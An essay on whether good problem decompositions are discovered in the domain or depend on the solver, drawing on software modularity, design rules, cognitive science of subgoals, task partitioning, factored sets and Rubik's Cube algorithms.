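| A's data structure | nothing | the interface |
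| B's algorithm | A's data structure, B's data structure | the interface, B's data structure |
| B's data structure | B's algorithm | B's algorithm |
| The interface | (does not exist) | nothing |

Alexander took the links between requirements as given. Here the designers add a decision that wasn't on the list, the interface, and this removes the link between A and B. Both programs now depend on the interface, so somebody has to settle it first and then leave it unchanged.

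Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark, of Harvard Business School, built a theory of industry on such decisions in *Design Rules* (2000). They define a *design rule* as a decision that designers fix early and make known to everyone, so that others can work separately. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, a paper drawn from the book, distinguishes hidden modules, whose decisions don't affect other modules, from visible ones, which contain the rules the designers of hidden modules must follow.

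Their main historical case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers announced in 1964. IBM had been selling several lines of computers that could not run each other's programs, so customers who outgrew a machine often had to rewrite their software. A group of designers fixed the set of instructions that every System/360 model would carry out and a standard way of attaching devices such as tape drives. Different teams could then build the models with very different circuits, and customers could move their programs from a small model to a large one.

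Baldwin and Clark calculate the value of this freedom by treating each module as an option in the financial sense, a right that its owner may use but doesn't have to. In the kitchen and bathroom example, suppose a redesign of either room is equally likely to be worth £1,000 more or £1,000 less than the present room, whatever happens in the other. If the owner has to accept or reject both redesigns together, she gains £2,000 in a quarter of cases and nothing otherwise, so her average gain is £500. If she can accept them separately, she gains an average of £500 from each, or £1,000 in total. In the general version, where results follow a bell curve and the overall uncertainty stays the same, dividing a design into n modules multiplies the value of one round of redesign by √n, before costs.

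Parnas saw the same benefit in an early course on software engineering. He divided a program into five modules and assigned each module to a group of four students, who each wrote their own version from the same specification. Combining one version of each module gave 4⁵ = 1,024 possible programs. According to Parnas, the class tested 25 of them and made them work.

A defender of the domain-fixed view can point out that the calculation assumes the two redesigns don't always succeed or fail together. If they did, the owner would average £1,000 whether or not she could separate them, so the option to separate them would be worth nothing. A design rule that lets the bathroom designer work without consulting the kitchen designer can't prevent both redesigns from failing if they share a builder who goes bankrupt.

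Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001), in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*, applied the theory to Parnas's index. They thought that work on information hiding had focused too much on making changes easy and too little on what the changes were worth. They represented the index in dependency matrices, extended these to include conditions outside the designers' control, such as the size of the input, and valued the designs as options. The results were consistent with Parnas's conclusions, because the theory counts the cost of altering every module that depends on the one being replaced. Suppose a better way of storing lines is worth three times what it costs to alter one module. Switching to it is worthwhile in the hiding design, where only one module has to be altered, but not in the step design, where five do.

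Cai and Sullivan later wrote both designs as sets of logical constraints and had a computer derive the matrices. The step design is modular too, because its remaining choices are independent once the programmers have agreed on nine shared decisions about data formats and how to call each function. But three of those nine, the formats for lines, shifts and the sorted list, depend on the size of the input. The hiding design has six shared decisions, all of them interfaces, and none depends on any of the four outside conditions in the model. If an operator had a bigger collection of titles, the programmers would therefore have to revisit their shared decisions in the step design, but not in the hiding design. This describes the advantage of Parnas's hiding design more exactly than calling one design modular and the other not, but it holds only for the outside conditions included in the model.

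### What a single hierarchy gives up

A concern that affects every module is harder to handle. Suppose the library's security officer wants a record of every action the index program takes. Every module takes actions, so programmers have to put logging code in all of them, whether the program is divided by processing steps or by the decisions each module hides. They could organise the program around logging and security instead, but then the code for storing lines would be scattered across modules.

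Peri Tarr, Harold Ossher and colleagues named this problem the "tyranny of the dominant decomposition" in *N Degrees of Separation* (1999). Most programming languages let programmers divide a program in one main way, and any concern that doesn't fit that division ends up spread across the modules and mixed with other code. The same problem arises in building a house. If three trades each work in ten rooms, there are thirty jobs to divide among teams. If a manager assigns a team to each room, a new wiring regulation affects all ten teams, but if she assigns a team to each trade, a change to one room affects all three. Since every trade works in every room, the jobs give her no reason to prefer either division, and she has to consider which kind of change matters more.

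Alexander met the same difficulty in cities and concluded that the parts should overlap. Some software engineers tried to get around it with *aspect-oriented* languages, in which a programmer writes the logging code once and lists the places where a tool should insert it. That removes much of the repetition, but the list refers to the main division, so a programmer who reorganises the modules can break the logging without noticing. Cai and Sullivan can give logging or security its own variable in their constraint models, like any other decision, though they leave the question of how far this goes to later work. Designers don't need a dominant division on paper, but they do when they have to divide the code into files and the work among teams.

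Software engineers also disagree about what to separate. *What You See Is What It Does* (2025) points out that many of their schemes can be seen as attempts to achieve what Edsger Dijkstra called the separation of concerns. A few years after Parnas, and apparently without knowing his work, Stevens, Myers and Constantine proposed that modules should have little coupling between them and much *cohesion*, meaning that the code inside each belongs together. In the method that grew out of this, programmers judged cohesion by how control and data flow through the code, which is closer to the flowchart Parnas rejected than to his list of decisions. This disagreement doesn't prove that there is no fact about what to separate, since experts can disagree about facts, but these experts were partly measuring different things.

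In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), the philosopher Nelson Goodman defended a similar position about the world in general. He argued that we can describe the world only within some system of description, and that several conflicting systems can be right. One of his ways of making a world is composition and decomposition, which includes dividing wholes into parts and kinds into subkinds. He didn't think every description was right, since a description can fail to fit. Israel Scheffler objected that people did not make the stars, which existed before anyone described them. Goodman replied that we make a star as we make a constellation, by putting its parts together and marking off its boundaries.

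Scheffler seems to have the better argument. Gravity holds a star's matter together, while hardly anything holds a constellation together except the point of view of people on Earth. Astronomers from two cultures can draw different constellations and still agree on how many stars are in them. Goodman's comparison thus pairs a boundary that people find with one that they draw, and an account of decomposition should distinguish the two.

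John Dupré's position is easier to defend. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), he argues that there are many ways to classify living things, that they cut across each other, and that several can be equally real. He calls this view promiscuous realism. For example, botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family. A cook has no use for that group, but the differences in taste she cares about are as real as the differences in flowers the botanists cared about.

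His examples count against uniqueness but not against discovery, because the taste of onions isn't something anyone decided. The cook and the botanist each found a real pattern and then chose the one they needed. Two classifications can also coexist more easily than two decompositions. The cook and the botanist can sort the same plants differently without conflict, but two managers who divide the same thirty jobs differently, one by room and one by trade, will give the same job to different people.

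### A list of changes is a forecast

Defenders of the domain-fixed view can make a good reply, that Parnas's list of likely changes is a forecast about the world. Designers don't decide whether memory will get cheaper or collections of titles will grow, and if they guess wrong, they will hide the wrong things. On this view, information hiding is a way of discovering structure, and that structure includes what will happen to the program in the future.

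Parnas's own experience supports the reply. On reflection, he decided that his circular shifter revealed too much. Its interface fixed the order of the shifted lines, which ruled out a version that would produce them already in alphabetical order. He called this a design error. In later slides on why information hiding is harder than it looks, he gives a "Major Flaw in my KWIC Index" as an example of an unnoticed assumption, and lists the remark "Oh, too bad we changed it" among the difficulties. If designers could decide what makes a division good, it is hard to see how he could have made an error.

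Cai and Sullivan found another dependency that Parnas had apparently not noticed. Suppose the program packs its lines into a small memory and keeps full copies of the shifted lines. When the input grows large, a programmer moves the lines to disk. But full copies make sense only with a small input or a large memory, so the programmer must also go back to storing the shifts as a table of positions. Two decisions that Parnas had hidden in separate modules therefore change together. Cai and Sullivan call the dependency arguably spurious, since moving lines to disk doesn't make the input grow. They add that it could become real if the disk proved too expensive and the customer agreed to smaller inputs, which would then affect other decisions.

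The computer also corrected the matrices that the researchers had earlier drawn by hand, which missed at least three dependencies and included two that should not have been there. Even for a program of this size, specialists who had studied it closely were wrong about some of its dependencies. The hiding design has only 20 variables, but deriving its matrix took about 24 hours, and Cai and Sullivan prove that the general problem is NP-complete. This makes it hard to settle on a good division in advance on either view, because a designer needs to know the dependencies whether the aim is to choose well or to discover the right division.

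But even a perfect forecast would leave something to decide. If the designers of the index knew that there would be ten changes to storage and ten requests like the one for page numbers, they would still have to ask who pays for each change and how soon the customer needs it. Cai and Sullivan's *A Value-Oriented Theory of Modularity in Design* describes two engineers at a small company that depended on selling improvements to a software tool to one large customer. The engineers could estimate accurately how long each improvement would take, but they disliked the system's design and faced a dilemma over restructuring it. A forecast of the customer's orders would help them, but they would still have to decide how much of this year's income to give up for cheaper changes later.

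The forecast of what will change also depends partly on how the program is divided. People make easy changes more often than hard ones, so a designer who hides the storage format can expect more experiments with storage. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2002) advise programmers to put decisions that are likely to change inside modules and those that are unlikely to change in the interfaces. But a decision often becomes unlikely to change because it is in an interface, where hundreds of other programs rely on it. This weakens the reply considerably, because a designer, unlike an astronomer forecasting an eclipse, can affect the outcome. Announcing that a format is permanent makes it more likely to be.

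Programmers can disagree about how to divide a program even when they have the same code and the same history of changes. In *Lumpers & Splitters*, Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on software design, describes tidying up a drawing program called Excalidraw. He first moved pieces of code next to each other if people had tended to change them together, which follows the record of changes about as closely as a programmer can. He then began to collect the code for shared drawing in a separate module, but one day he found that somebody had moved all the logic back into the main file. Beck calls himself a splitter, who likes small parts because he can't deal with much complexity at once, and the others lumpers, who want to see everything in one place. This is one anecdote, and one side may simply have been wrong. Beck's explanation also has as much to do with the programmers' abilities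 as with their freedom to choose.

### The hard case of System/360

The forecast reply is least convincing for System/360, because its shared rules did not exist until IBM's designers wrote them. For example, they had to decide whether a character should take six bits, as on many earlier machines, or eight. Six bits saved memory and were enough for capital letters, digits and some punctuation, while eight left room for lowercase letters. The designers chose eight, and most of the industry eventually followed. Someone who had studied every computer on the market in 1961 could have listed the advantages of each size, but could not have learned from those machines which one System/360 would use. Nor could the designers have forecast how often the instruction set would change, since IBM was about to decide that.

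A defender of the domain-fixed view can still argue that the domain determined where the rule went. A program depends mostly on what a computer's instructions do and very little on how the circuits carry them out, so there was already a narrow interface between programs and circuits. IBM also needed the right technology. Most of the models used microprogramming, in which a small built-in memory held the steps for each instruction. This let a cheap machine carry out the same instructions as an expensive one, only more slowly. Without it, a common instruction set would probably have made the small models too expensive. The designers had to discover these facts, which limited what they could do.

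But the rule then changed the dependencies that the domain-fixed view takes as given. Before 1964, a company's payroll program depended on the line of computers it had bought. Afterwards, if the company bought from the new family, the program depended on a published set of instructions that later machines kept. Similarly, the standard for attaching devices let other firms build tape and disk drives that plugged into IBM's computers, and these firms came to compete with IBM for its customers. Someone who mapped the industry's dependencies in 1970 would have found a natural-looking boundary between computers and drives, and might have thought it had always been there.

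Fred Brooks, who managed the same project and led the early work on the family's operating system, OS/360, wanted every programmer to see the details of every part, which the University of Washington notes contrast with information hiding. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks called Parnas's approach a recipe for disaster, but in the 1995 anniversary edition he wrote that Parnas had been right and he had been wrong. So one of the people with the most freedom to choose how to divide this work came to think that there had been a right answer about how much to hide.

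Writing down a design rule is also not enough to make it binding. The matrices that Cai and Sullivan derived are symmetrical because, logically, a change to a module can force a change to the interface just as easily as the reverse. They remark that this often happens in practice, and that true design rules arise only when nobody can change the interface. IBM could hold its own teams to the System/360 rules, and it sold so many computers that other firms had good reason to follow them. If a small manufacturer had published the same instruction set in 1964, probably nobody else would have built anything to fit it.

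## The case that the best decomposition depends on who is solving and why

A small manufacturer in 1964 might have done better to divide the work of designing its computers differently from IBM. On the solver-relative view, such cases are normal because the domain rules out most divisions, but which of the rest is best depends on the solver's memory, search method, communication overhead and aims.

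In the kitchen and bathroom example, two planners need exactly as much search as two fitters and a plumber, but the two arrangements suit different offices. If the bathroom planner also does the last four sums, the two planners exchange three messages (two numbers from the kitchen planner and one decision back), and the busier planner works out 12 entries. With a plumber in the middle, there are six messages (two numbers from each fitter and one decision back to each), but nobody works out more than eight entries. An office whose staff are hard to reach should use two planners, and an office where nobody can cope with more than ten entries should use three people. Both should avoid the division into {a,d,e} and {b,c,f}, which takes more search than either arrangement.

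### Putting a price on thinking

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) formalize this view in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. In their example, someone wants to walk from work to the post office but doesn't know the way. It may be easier to plan a route to a familiar café and then another from there to the post office, even if the whole walk is a little longer.

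Their model has three levels. At the lowest, a planner searches for a route from a place s to a subgoal z, and the score is

R(s,z) = average of (− length of the route − time spent searching).

At the middle level, the walker has a set Z of possible subgoals and picks the best sequence of them on the way to the goal g:

V(s) = max over z in Z, or z = g, of [R(s,z) + V(z)], with V(g) = 0.

The goal is always one of the options, so the walker can ignore the subgoals and plan the whole route at once. At the top level, the best Z is the one with the highest average V over all the journeys the walker might have to make.

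Suppose the streets form an endless grid, the post office is ten blocks away, and the walker plans by *breadth-first search*, which checks every corner one block away, then those two blocks away, and so on. There are 2d² + 2d + 1 corners within d blocks, so a direct search may have to check 221 of them. If the café is halfway along a shortest route, each half of the search checks at most 61, or 122 together. The scoring formula counts a block walked the same as a corner checked, so in the worst case the score improves from −231 to −132. A café six blocks from both ends makes the walk two blocks longer, but its score of −182 still beats the direct search. If checking a corner takes a walker less than about a twenty-fifth of the effort of walking a block, planning the whole route at once is better than taking this detour.

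The best decomposition also depends on the search method. In *iterative deepening*, the planner follows one route at a time up to a length limit, then starts again with a higher limit. It has to remember only the current route, but it checks the same corners repeatedly. Planning the ten-block walk this way can take about 110,000 search steps, but only about 1,300 if the planner splits the route at a café halfway. A walker who turns at random doesn't benefit from a stop on the way. On a single square block, he needs four steps on average to reach the opposite corner, but six if he has to visit a particular corner first, because he would often have reached the goal without passing that corner.

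Correa and colleagues then asked whether changing the search method also changes which subgoal is best. They scored every place as a possible subgoal in all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. Iterative deepening mostly favoured places that lie on many shortest routes (those with high *betweenness centrality*). When the model made using a subgoal mandatory, random walking favoured places with many neighbours. Breadth-first search produced a third pattern. The maps and journeys were the same each time, so this is direct evidence that the best subgoal depends on the search method.

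Some of that result comes from the definition, since any score that includes search time will depend on how the solver searches. Four of the same researchers had already made this dependence explicit in *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs* (2020). The more informative finding is that the dependence matters more in some networks than in others. In a ten-place network with two dense halves and a single link between them, all the models that the researchers examined closely picked much the same subgoals, at the link. When a domain has such a strong bottleneck, the solver's search method has little effect on the choice. The models picked different subgoals on networks with no obvious bottleneck or a lopsided one.

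### Which subgoals people choose

An older theory, from *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014), leaves out the effort of planning. It judges a division of a map by how easily a learner using it can find the right behaviour by trial and error across a set of tasks. The learner divides the map into regions and stores a routine for reaching each exit from a region. In a simulation with four rooms, a learner with routines for reaching the doorways found the shortest route much sooner than one with no routines, and one with routines for reaching the corners was the slowest of the three.

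The division that makes learning easiest is provably also the one that gives the shortest description of the right behaviour. Suppose twelve journeys all cross the same three places, each place has three ways out, and all the journeys make the same choice at each place. Recording one choice among three takes about 1.6 bits, so recording all 36 choices takes about 57. A learner with a stored routine for the three places records those three choices once, which takes about 5 bits. For each journey it then records only that it picked the routine from four options (the three ways out and the routine itself), which takes 2 bits. The total is about 29 bits. If only one journey used the routine, storing it would lengthen the description from about 5 bits to 7. So the best division depends on which tasks the learner will face, though not on how long it takes to plan them.

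In the first experiment, forty people learned a town of ten locations by memorising each location's three neighbours, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, they chose one of the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as the others. In another experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing a single boundary between the theory's regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen people mostly took the solution with one boundary, and seven mostly took the other.

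These results fit the idea that people plan around bottlenecks, but they can't show whether people choose subgoals to reduce the amount of search, because both theories predict the same subgoals in a town like this one. The predictions differ when the bottleneck is a place instead of a link. Suppose everyone crossing a town has to pass through one square, which has two streets leading out on each side. A method that divides the town into regions has to put the square in one of them, say the west. The boundary then cuts the two eastern streets, and the places at the ends of those streets (the square and its two eastern neighbours) count equally as subgoals. If people choose subgoals to reduce search, the square is the best one. The predictions can also differ where there are no clear regions, because the best subgoals for iterative deepening are then places that are close to everywhere else.

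Correa and colleagues ran a larger experiment to distinguish between the theories. Of the 952 people who finished it, they kept the 806 who had learned to navigate reasonably well. Each person learned one of 30 networks, drawn at random from 1,676 suitable ones. The locations appeared as icons arranged randomly around a circle, so distances on the screen didn't reveal distances in the network. During a trip, people saw only the links from their current location. After 30 longer trips and 30 single-step ones, they answered 21 questions about which locations they would use as subgoals. The table shows how much better each theory predicted the answers than random guessing did. Higher scores are better, and those in the last column are lower throughout partly because each person answered that question only once.

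| Theory | Which subgoal would you set? | Where would you stop on the way? | Where would you teleport to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Search cost, breadth-first | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Solway and colleagues | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Search cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |

Among the theories of what people ought to do, search cost with iterative deepening did best on all three questions. There is no agreed way to translate regions into subgoals, so part of its lead over the older theory may come from the method Correa and colleagues used. In a symmetrical town, the square fits equally well in either region, and Solway and colleagues themselves expected people to choose it.

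The last row is awkward for the solver-relative view. Betweenness centrality predicted the answers best, and anyone can calculate it from the map and the list of journeys without knowing anything about the traveller. A defender of the domain-fixed view could say people had found the important places. Correa and colleagues suggest instead that people use betweenness as an easy way to estimate which subgoals save them the most thinking. Both explanations fit the data, because the experiment varied the map but not the solver. A better test would keep the map the same, give half the participants something else to remember, and see whether their subgoals differed.

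The researchers also could not tell which search method people were using, and their instructions suggested setting subgoals. People's stated subgoals were modestly related to the routes they took. When there were several shortest routes, people chose one that passed through their stated subgoal 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% if they had chosen at random.

### Who has to talk to whom

When several people share the work, the best division also depends on how often they will need to consult each other. In *Task Partitioning*, von Hippel (1990) defines the interdependence of two tasks in an innovation project as the probability that doing one to specification will require related problem-solving in the other.

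One of his examples is a pair of interior decorators. Giving each half of the same room seems absurd, because whatever one does on the left will force the other to adapt on the right. But if both work for a hotel chain and follow a strict formula, half a room each may be acceptable, and so may giving one the windows and the other the furniture. The curtains still have to match the chairs, so the dependencies in the room haven't changed, but the decorators can handle them by following the formula. Someone who holds the design-choice view would call the formula a design rule, and that seems right. The example still shows that two pairs of decorators can have good reasons to divide the same room differently, because only one pair still has problems to solve.

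In von Hippel's car example, a car maker can design a component in detail itself or leave that to the firm that will manufacture it. Keeping the work makes it easy for the component's designers to talk to those working on neighbouring parts, while handing it over makes it easy for them to talk to the people who run the factory. If every problem that crosses the boundary between the two companies costs the same extra amount, the car maker should hand over the component when problems with manufacturing are more likely than problems with neighbouring parts. Von Hippel therefore expected a gain from handing over the alternator, which involves few trade-offs with other components, and a loss from handing over the plastic air ducts, which are bulky and have to fit around everything else.

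These are an expert's guesses. He cites an estimate by Kim Clark and colleagues that bringing another 20% of the engineering in-house would add eight months to the development of a new car. The estimate suggests that outsourcing often saves time, but it doesn't show that the saving depends on the component in the way he describes.

A firm can also make it easier to work across the boundary. He describes Japanese development teams of 30 people or fewer, including those behind a Honda car and a Canon camera, whose members shared information across every function and stage of the project. A team like that can tolerate a division of work that would cause constant trouble in a company whose departments rarely meet. Other aims can outweigh efficiency. Bringing a supplier in early may produce a better component, but it also makes leaks about the product more likely.

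### Useful pieces that disappear

Each of these divisions corresponds to something in the finished work, such as a stop on the route or a part of the car. In a forum discussion of how to divide the AI alignment problem, one participant wanted every good subproblem to involve only one or a few components of the eventual system, so that different groups could work without getting in each other's way.

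Another participant replied with the example of *logical induction*, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work, began by listing smaller properties that such a method should have. He found systems with one property each, then systems with several, and eventually one with them all. The final method has no parts that correspond to the listed properties. The participant thought that solving one piece is useful even if the solution doesn't fit with anyone else's, because it shows one way to get that property and can suggest others.

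Strictly speaking, this list was not a decomposition, because it had no rule for combining the partial systems into a whole. The example therefore doesn't refute the first participant, who was describing what teams need to build something together. It shows that a researcher who wants ideas and a manager who wants parts that fit should divide the same problem differently. Nobody knows how long Garrabrant would have taken without the list, so it is harder to say how much it helped.

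A second forum discussion was about what counts as a subproblem. *Factored Cognition* is a series of posts on repeatedly dividing hard problems into simpler ones. In one post, the author proposes that a subproblem is a part whose solution is short. An hour of thinking about a chess position gives a player many insights that are hard to sum up, but the answer to "How good is this move?" may be "terrible".

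A reader raised a counterexample in which two separate calculations each produce a long string of 0s and 1s, and the problem is to mark every position where the strings differ. Giving each calculation to a different helper seems reasonable even though both answers are long, because comparing them is easy. The reader suggested judging a division by something like the total work needed to solve the problem that way, including writing out the questions and any work that helpers repeat. The author replied that each helper could compare half of the positions instead, which would make the answers shorter.

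The reader's measure can settle which division is better. Suppose each calculation takes time T, reading an answer takes 1 unit of time per character, and each string has n characters. Giving each helper one calculation takes 2T + 2n in total. If a helper has to do a whole calculation to get even half of a string, giving each helper half of the positions takes 4T + n, because both helpers do both calculations. The second division takes less time only if n is greater than 2T. It therefore suits a slow reader with fast helpers, and the first suits the opposite case. The length of the answers matters, as the author thought, but it is only one of several factors.

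The total should also include the computation used to find the division. Correa and colleagues point out that finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more computation than just solving the task. So finding the subgoals that score highest on their formula is worthwhile only if the traveller will reuse them on many journeys or can estimate them with little computation.

### Dividing before understanding

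Someone new to a domain is in an even worse position because they don't yet know the dependencies. The formula assumes the traveller knows every link on the map, but the people in the experiment were learning the map as they went. On the longer trips, they took 36% more steps than necessary in the first half of their training and 20% more in the second. A traveller who has explored only one side of town can choose the best subgoal on the part of the map she knows, then find a bridge the next day that makes it a poor choice.

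For very novel projects, von Hippel recommends dividing the work as it unfolds. Suppose a team wants to build a computer faster than any existing one at certain calculations. It could use one very fast processor or many processors in parallel. The first approach would make designing and manufacturing the processor the main subproblem, while the second would lead to subproblems in architecture and software. Until the team has looked into both, it can't list the tasks, let alone decide which of them to keep together. He thinks an early mistake needn't do much harm, because not all tasks depend on each other, and a bad division in one area may leave the gains in others intact.

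Redividing the work every so often, as a commenter on *The Plan* also advised, can make finished work worthless. People may also try to save what they have done by adapting it badly to the new plan. A team that redivides its work every week will waste much of it, but it will be stuck with its first guess if it never revises. How often to revise therefore depends on the solver, because it depends on how fast the team is learning and how much work each change would throw away.

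### Discovery by another name?

A defender of the domain-fixed view can accept nearly all of this and still hold that view. Once somebody specifies the map, the journeys and the search method, the best subgoals follow from the formula. The traveller doesn't choose them and can be wrong about them. Provisional divisions improve because people learn facts about the domain that were true all along. On this reading, Wentworth's claim that solvers don't get to choose the factorisation holds as long as the problem is defined to include who has to solve it and with what.

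But this answer gives up independence, which was part of the strongest form of the domain-fixed view. If the best division depended on the domain alone, competent solvers who disagreed about it could not all be right. In the example of the two strings, the slow reader and the fast reader disagree, yet each has the best division for their own situation. Someone who wants to copy another team's division therefore has to check whether that team had similar limits and aims.

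The broader idea of the problem also includes things that people decide. A person can't do much to change her working memory quickly, but a firm can put two teams in one building, hire a plumber, or write a formula for its decorators. Each of these changes which division is best. The firm still has to discover which division suits each arrangement, but it chooses the arrangement, perhaps with a particular division in mind.

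Revision also may not always lead to the same decomposition. Von Hippel notes that a team designing a car's engine and transmission as one task will probably come up with a different design from a team that separates them, and will learn more about how the two interact. The first division thus affects the evidence people have when they revise it. A team that began with separate tasks may never see the interactions that would have led it to combine them.

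On the solver-relative view, good decompositions are therefore partly discovered, and how much so depends on how much of the solver is fixed. A traveller with a given memory and a given errand can fairly be said to discover the best subgoals. "Discover" is less accurate for a company that can reorganise itself, because its managers can change some of the facts that determine which decomposition is best.

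## Is there only one natural decomposition?

Every whole number above 1 has exactly one list of prime factors, apart from their order. One person may start factorising 60 as 6 × 10 and another as 4 × 15, but both end up with 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 once only primes are left. If all problems were like this, the domain-fixed view would be right that each has only one natural decomposition.

But the theorem is only about the finest division. Someone laying 60 tiles in a rectangle needs exactly two factors and can choose from five pairs, not counting a single row of 60. Uniqueness also depends on which pieces are allowed. Suppose we allow only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21. The product of any two is also allowed. But 9, 21 and 49 can't be factored further, because 3 and 7 aren't allowed. So 441 has two finest factorisations, 9 × 49 and 21 × 21.

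A similar theorem holds for networks. In graph theory, a *module* (not the same as a module of a program) is a group of points such that every point outside the group has lines either to all its members or to none. In 1967 the Hungarian mathematician Tibor Gallai published results that give every network exactly one tree of such groups. In the drawing of the six decisions about a kitchen and a bathroom, {a,b} is a module because c has lines to both a and b, and d, e and f have lines to neither. {e,f} is a module for the same reason, but {a,b,c} isn't, because d has a line to c but not to a or b. Gallai's tree therefore divides the decisions into {a,b}, c, d and {e,f}, and everyone who applies the definition correctly will get that answer.

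The division from Gallai's tree cuts five lines, compared with one for the division by rooms. The two divisions answer different questions. Gallai's tree shows which decisions have the same outside dependencies, while the division by rooms forms the two groups with the fewest dependencies between them. The network determines a single right answer to each question, but the planners have to decide which question to ask.

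Gallai's tree is also unique partly because it leaves some choices open. If three decisions all depend on one another and on nothing else, any two of them form a module, and these pairs overlap. The tree includes only modules that don't partly overlap any other module, so it lists the three decisions side by side without pairing any of them.

### Four states, three questions

Both theorems start with some structure, either multiplication or a diagram of the dependencies. Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, studied what happens without such structure. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) points out that Judea Pearl's standard method for inferring causes from statistics requires researchers to supply a list of variables first. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom may therefore reason from the wrong variables. Garrabrant wanted to start with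 only the possible states of the world.

In his definition, a *factorisation* of a set of states is a set of questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one state. Take the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11. The numbers of answers must multiply to four, so there is either one question with four answers ("Which state is it?") or two questions with two answers each. In the second case, each answer has to fit exactly two states, one for each answer to the other question. There are three ways to split four states into two pairs:

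| State | First digit | Second digit | Digits equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Any two of these questions identify the state, which gives three factorisations. The fourth is the single question with four answers. Most people would call the two digits the parts and work out from them whether they are equal. Given only a list of states, we could just as well start with the first digit and whether the digits are equal, and work out the second digit.

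The number of factorisations grows quickly. For six states, we can arrange the states in a grid of two rows and three columns, and ask which row and which column a state is in. There are 720 ways to fill the grid, but reordering the rows or columns doesn't change the questions, so there are 720 / (2 × 6) = 60 different pairs of questions. The single question with six answers brings the total to 61. Eight states have 1,681 factorisations: 840 with a two-answer and a four-answer question, 840 with three yes-or-no questions, and one with a single eight-answer question. Seven states have only one factorisation, because 7 is prime.

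In an interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan), Garrabrant calls a factorisation a choice of which variables to treat as primitive. His example is the 32 strings of five binary digits. Nearly 7 × 10³¹ sets of five yes-or-no questions identify the strings equally well, including the seemingly obvious set that asks for each digit in turn.

A bare list of states therefore doesn't determine any parts, but adding probabilities can. Garrabrant's example is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, with the two properties independent. Adapting a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's, he calls the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. Colour and bleenness identify the symbol just as well as colour and number do. But suppose the symbol is 1 with probability 0.8 and blue with probability 0.7. Then the chance that it is bleen is 0.2 if it is blue and 0.8 if it is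 green, so colour and bleenness aren't independent. Number and bleenness aren't independent either, since the chance of bleen is 0.3 for a 1 and 0.7 for a 0. Only colour and number are independent of each other. Garrabrant takes this as a sign that they are the more primitive concepts and that bleenness is derived from them.

This depends on the probabilities being uneven. If blue and green are equally likely, number and bleenness are also independent, and if 0 and 1 are equally likely too, all three pairs are independent. Anyone who applied Garrabrant's rules to all three independences would reach the contradiction that bleenness is both more and less primitive than colour. His theory treats an independence as structural only if it would hold whatever the probabilities of the underlying factors, so a researcher has to judge which independences in the data are coincidences.

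A rule for how the states change can single out one decomposition, just as probabilities can. Suppose a room has a door that a spring always shuts within a minute, and a lamp that stays as it is. We can predict the door without knowing about the lamp, and vice versa. A third question is whether the room is in one of two states, door open with lamp on or door shut with lamp off. We can't predict its answer a minute from now from its present answer alone, because the door will be shut by then and the answer will depend on the lamp. The door and the lamp are therefore the only pair of yes-or-no questions in which each can be predicted from its own present answer.

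Garrabrant's count is compatible with the domain-fixed view, whose defenders mean more by "the problem" than a list of states. But it shows how much the choice of decomposition has to rest on the dependencies. When a designer is unsure of them, as Alexander was with many of the links in his village, the states alone don't determine which decomposition to use.

### Several routes to a solved cube

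A Rubik's Cube has several good decompositions, even though nobody has to guess its dependencies. Its rules are complete, and it has exactly 43,252,003,274,489,856,000 positions.

The mathematician Morwen Thistlethwaite divided the solution into four stages. At each stage, the solver looks up a sequence of turns that leads to a position from which a smaller set of turns is enough to finish. *Thistlethwaite's 52-move algorithm*, which reproduces his notes from 1981, lists the number of cases:

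| Stage | Turns allowed during the stage | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 2,048 |
| 2 | only half turns of top and bottom | 1,082,565 |
| 3 | only half turns of top, bottom, front and back | 29,400 |
| 4 | only half turns of every face | 663,552 |

The first number comes from the twelve edge pieces. Thistlethwaite calls an edge bad if returning it to its solved position takes an odd number of quarter turns of the top and bottom. The number of bad edges is always even, so the first eleven edges determine whether the twelfth is bad, which leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 cases. In the second stage, the solver untwists the corners and moves four particular edges into the middle layer. Those four edges can start in any of 495 sets of positions. Each corner has three possible twists, and the twists of seven corners determine the eighth, so there are 495 × 3⁷ = 1,082,565 cases.

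Herbert Kociemba's method for solving the Rubik's Cube has two stages, and *The Two-Phase Algorithm Coordinates* gives 2,217,093,120 cases for the first and 19,508,428,800 for the second. The first number is the product of the case counts for the first two of Thistlethwaite's four stages, and the second is the product for his last two. Apart from which way up the solver holds the cube, Kociemba kept the middle one of Thistlethwaite's three stopping points and dropped the others. In each method, the case counts multiply to the cube's total number of positions.

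They do so because each stopping point is a *subgroup*: a set of positions that includes the solved cube and that the solver can't leave by combining or undoing the sequences of turns that produce its members. Each sequence of turns brings a collection of scrambled positions into the subgroup. The collections for two different sequences are either identical or have no position in common, so they divide all the positions into collections the size of the subgroup, and the solver needs only one table entry per collection. If the solver aimed instead for an arbitrary set, such as all positions with exactly six edges in place, the collections would overlap irregularly and the numbers of cases would no longer multiply to the total. The solver would also have no restricted set of turns that was sure to keep the cube within the set.

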